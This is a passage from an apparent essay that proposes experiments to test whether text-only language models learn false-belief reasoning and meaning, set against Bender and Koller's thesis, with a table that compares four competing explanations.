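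Differences in attention complicated Kuhl's comparison of live speakers with recordings, but they would not arise here. If the model with the partner did better on both true and false beliefs, that would support the view that interaction teaches something text leaves out. If the two models did equally well, the advantage of conversation would come from its content, and a model could also get it by reading.

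### Beliefs that the training text never described

To rule out learned story outlines, researchers could test a model on kinds of belief that its training text didn't include. For example, they could train it on text that includes stories about mistaken identity but none about moved objects, then test it on moved objects.

A more demanding version would change how characters come to know things, as Thimmaiah and colleagues changed what "+" means. Suppose a story says that the people on some planet are blind and learn about their surroundings only by sound. Marta moves the wine while David stands beside her. In one case she makes no sound, and in the other the bottles clink. David should look in the old place in the silent case and in the new place when the bottles clink. A model that relies on whether David was absent would get the silent case wrong.

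Failure would be harder to interpret than success, because models find unfamiliar rules difficult in code too. Researchers should therefore also give the same model a story in which an unfamiliar rule applies to something without a mind, such as a camera that records only noisy events. If the model answered correctly about the camera but not about David, the difficulty would have more to do with beliefs than with unfamiliar rules.

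### What four explanations predict

The table compares four explanations of how a model correctly answers questions about false-belief stories. General state tracking uses the same process for what a map shows and what a character believes, while belief-specific modelling starts from what each character could perceive.

| Manipulation | Memorised templates | Word cues | General state tracking | Belief-specific modelling |
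|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove stories about mistaken characters | Success disappears | "Thinks" favours the old place less | Little change, if outdated maps and photographs remain | Beliefs suffer more than photographs |
| Remove mental-state verbs | Little change in stories about actions | The bias caused by "thinks" cannot form | Little change | Beliefs suffer more than photographs, if the verbs teach about minds |
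| Remove dialogue | Little change if narration remains | Little change if narration remains | Little change | Some loss, if conversation shows who knows what |
| Add a partner, with text held fixed | No change | No reliable gain | Facts and photographs improve as much as beliefs | True and false beliefs both improve |
| Use true-belief controls | Names the old place | Wrong after "thinks", right after an action | Right for one character, but may confuse two | Right with either wording and for every character |
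| Test new kinds of belief | Fails | Follows the verb, whatever the character knows | Succeeds if the story states who knows what | Succeeds when the model must infer who knows what |
| Patch activity between stories | The copied story's ending comes too | Changing the signal for "thinks" moves every answer | The same parts affect beliefs, photographs and code | Some parts affect only beliefs, one character at a time |

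The tests in the true-belief and patching rows need the least compute because they involve no new training. Existing results fit more than one column. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found the pattern expected from word cues, and the attention heads shared between beliefs and Python fit general state tracking. A model can use several methods at once, so these experiments would measure how much each contributes and probably wouldn't show that it uses only one.

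Belief-specific modelling is also the hardest to establish, because a model could learn about minds from any of the removed material and relearn it from what remains. The strongest evidence would come from a model that had read no stories about mistaken characters but still inferred what a character on the noisy planet knew, using parts that didn't affect its answers about cameras.

### What the definition puts out of reach

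Even that result would not refute the main thesis. If meaning is a link to something outside language, a system that turns text into text never has to show that it has such a link. Examining the system's internals would not refute the thesis either, because on the same account a network's internal representations lack the interpretations that conventional meanings need. And a system connected to a camera or a robot is no longer one that learned only from form.

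Matching text to unlabelled photographs comes closest to avoiding this problem, because the text model can stay unchanged. Defenders of the thesis can still argue that the link came from the photographs and the matching procedure. The data would not settle whether the text model had "almost" learned meaning beforehand or had learned only something useful for acquiring it.

High scores can also count against a system. Bender and Koller advise that if a system's score on a task exceeds the rate at which human annotators agree with each other, the task probably has statistical artefacts. The advice is sensible for datasets made quickly by paid workers. But when it is combined with a test that can always be made more sensitive, no result would clearly count as success.

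Experiments could refute several weaker claims that don't depend on the definition. One is that ordinary text contains no usable information about what words refer to. This would be refuted if the unpaired matching experiment succeeded for everyday objects with novels and news in place of captions.

The prediction that a system trained on form will fail a sensitive enough test can be tested if both sides agree on the test beforehand. They might agree to use new stories, both wordings, questions about every character and a base model with no instruction data. The pass mark could be the roughly 65-point difference that careful readers showed between false-belief and true-belief stories, and nobody could raise it after a model reached it.

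If learners need a partner, a model with one should outperform an otherwise identical model that reads the transcripts. Bender and Koller could also retreat to the weaker claim that text can teach these things, but only very inefficiently. Researchers could test that claim by measuring how many tokens a model needs to reach the same score with and without pictures, execution traces or a partner's responses.
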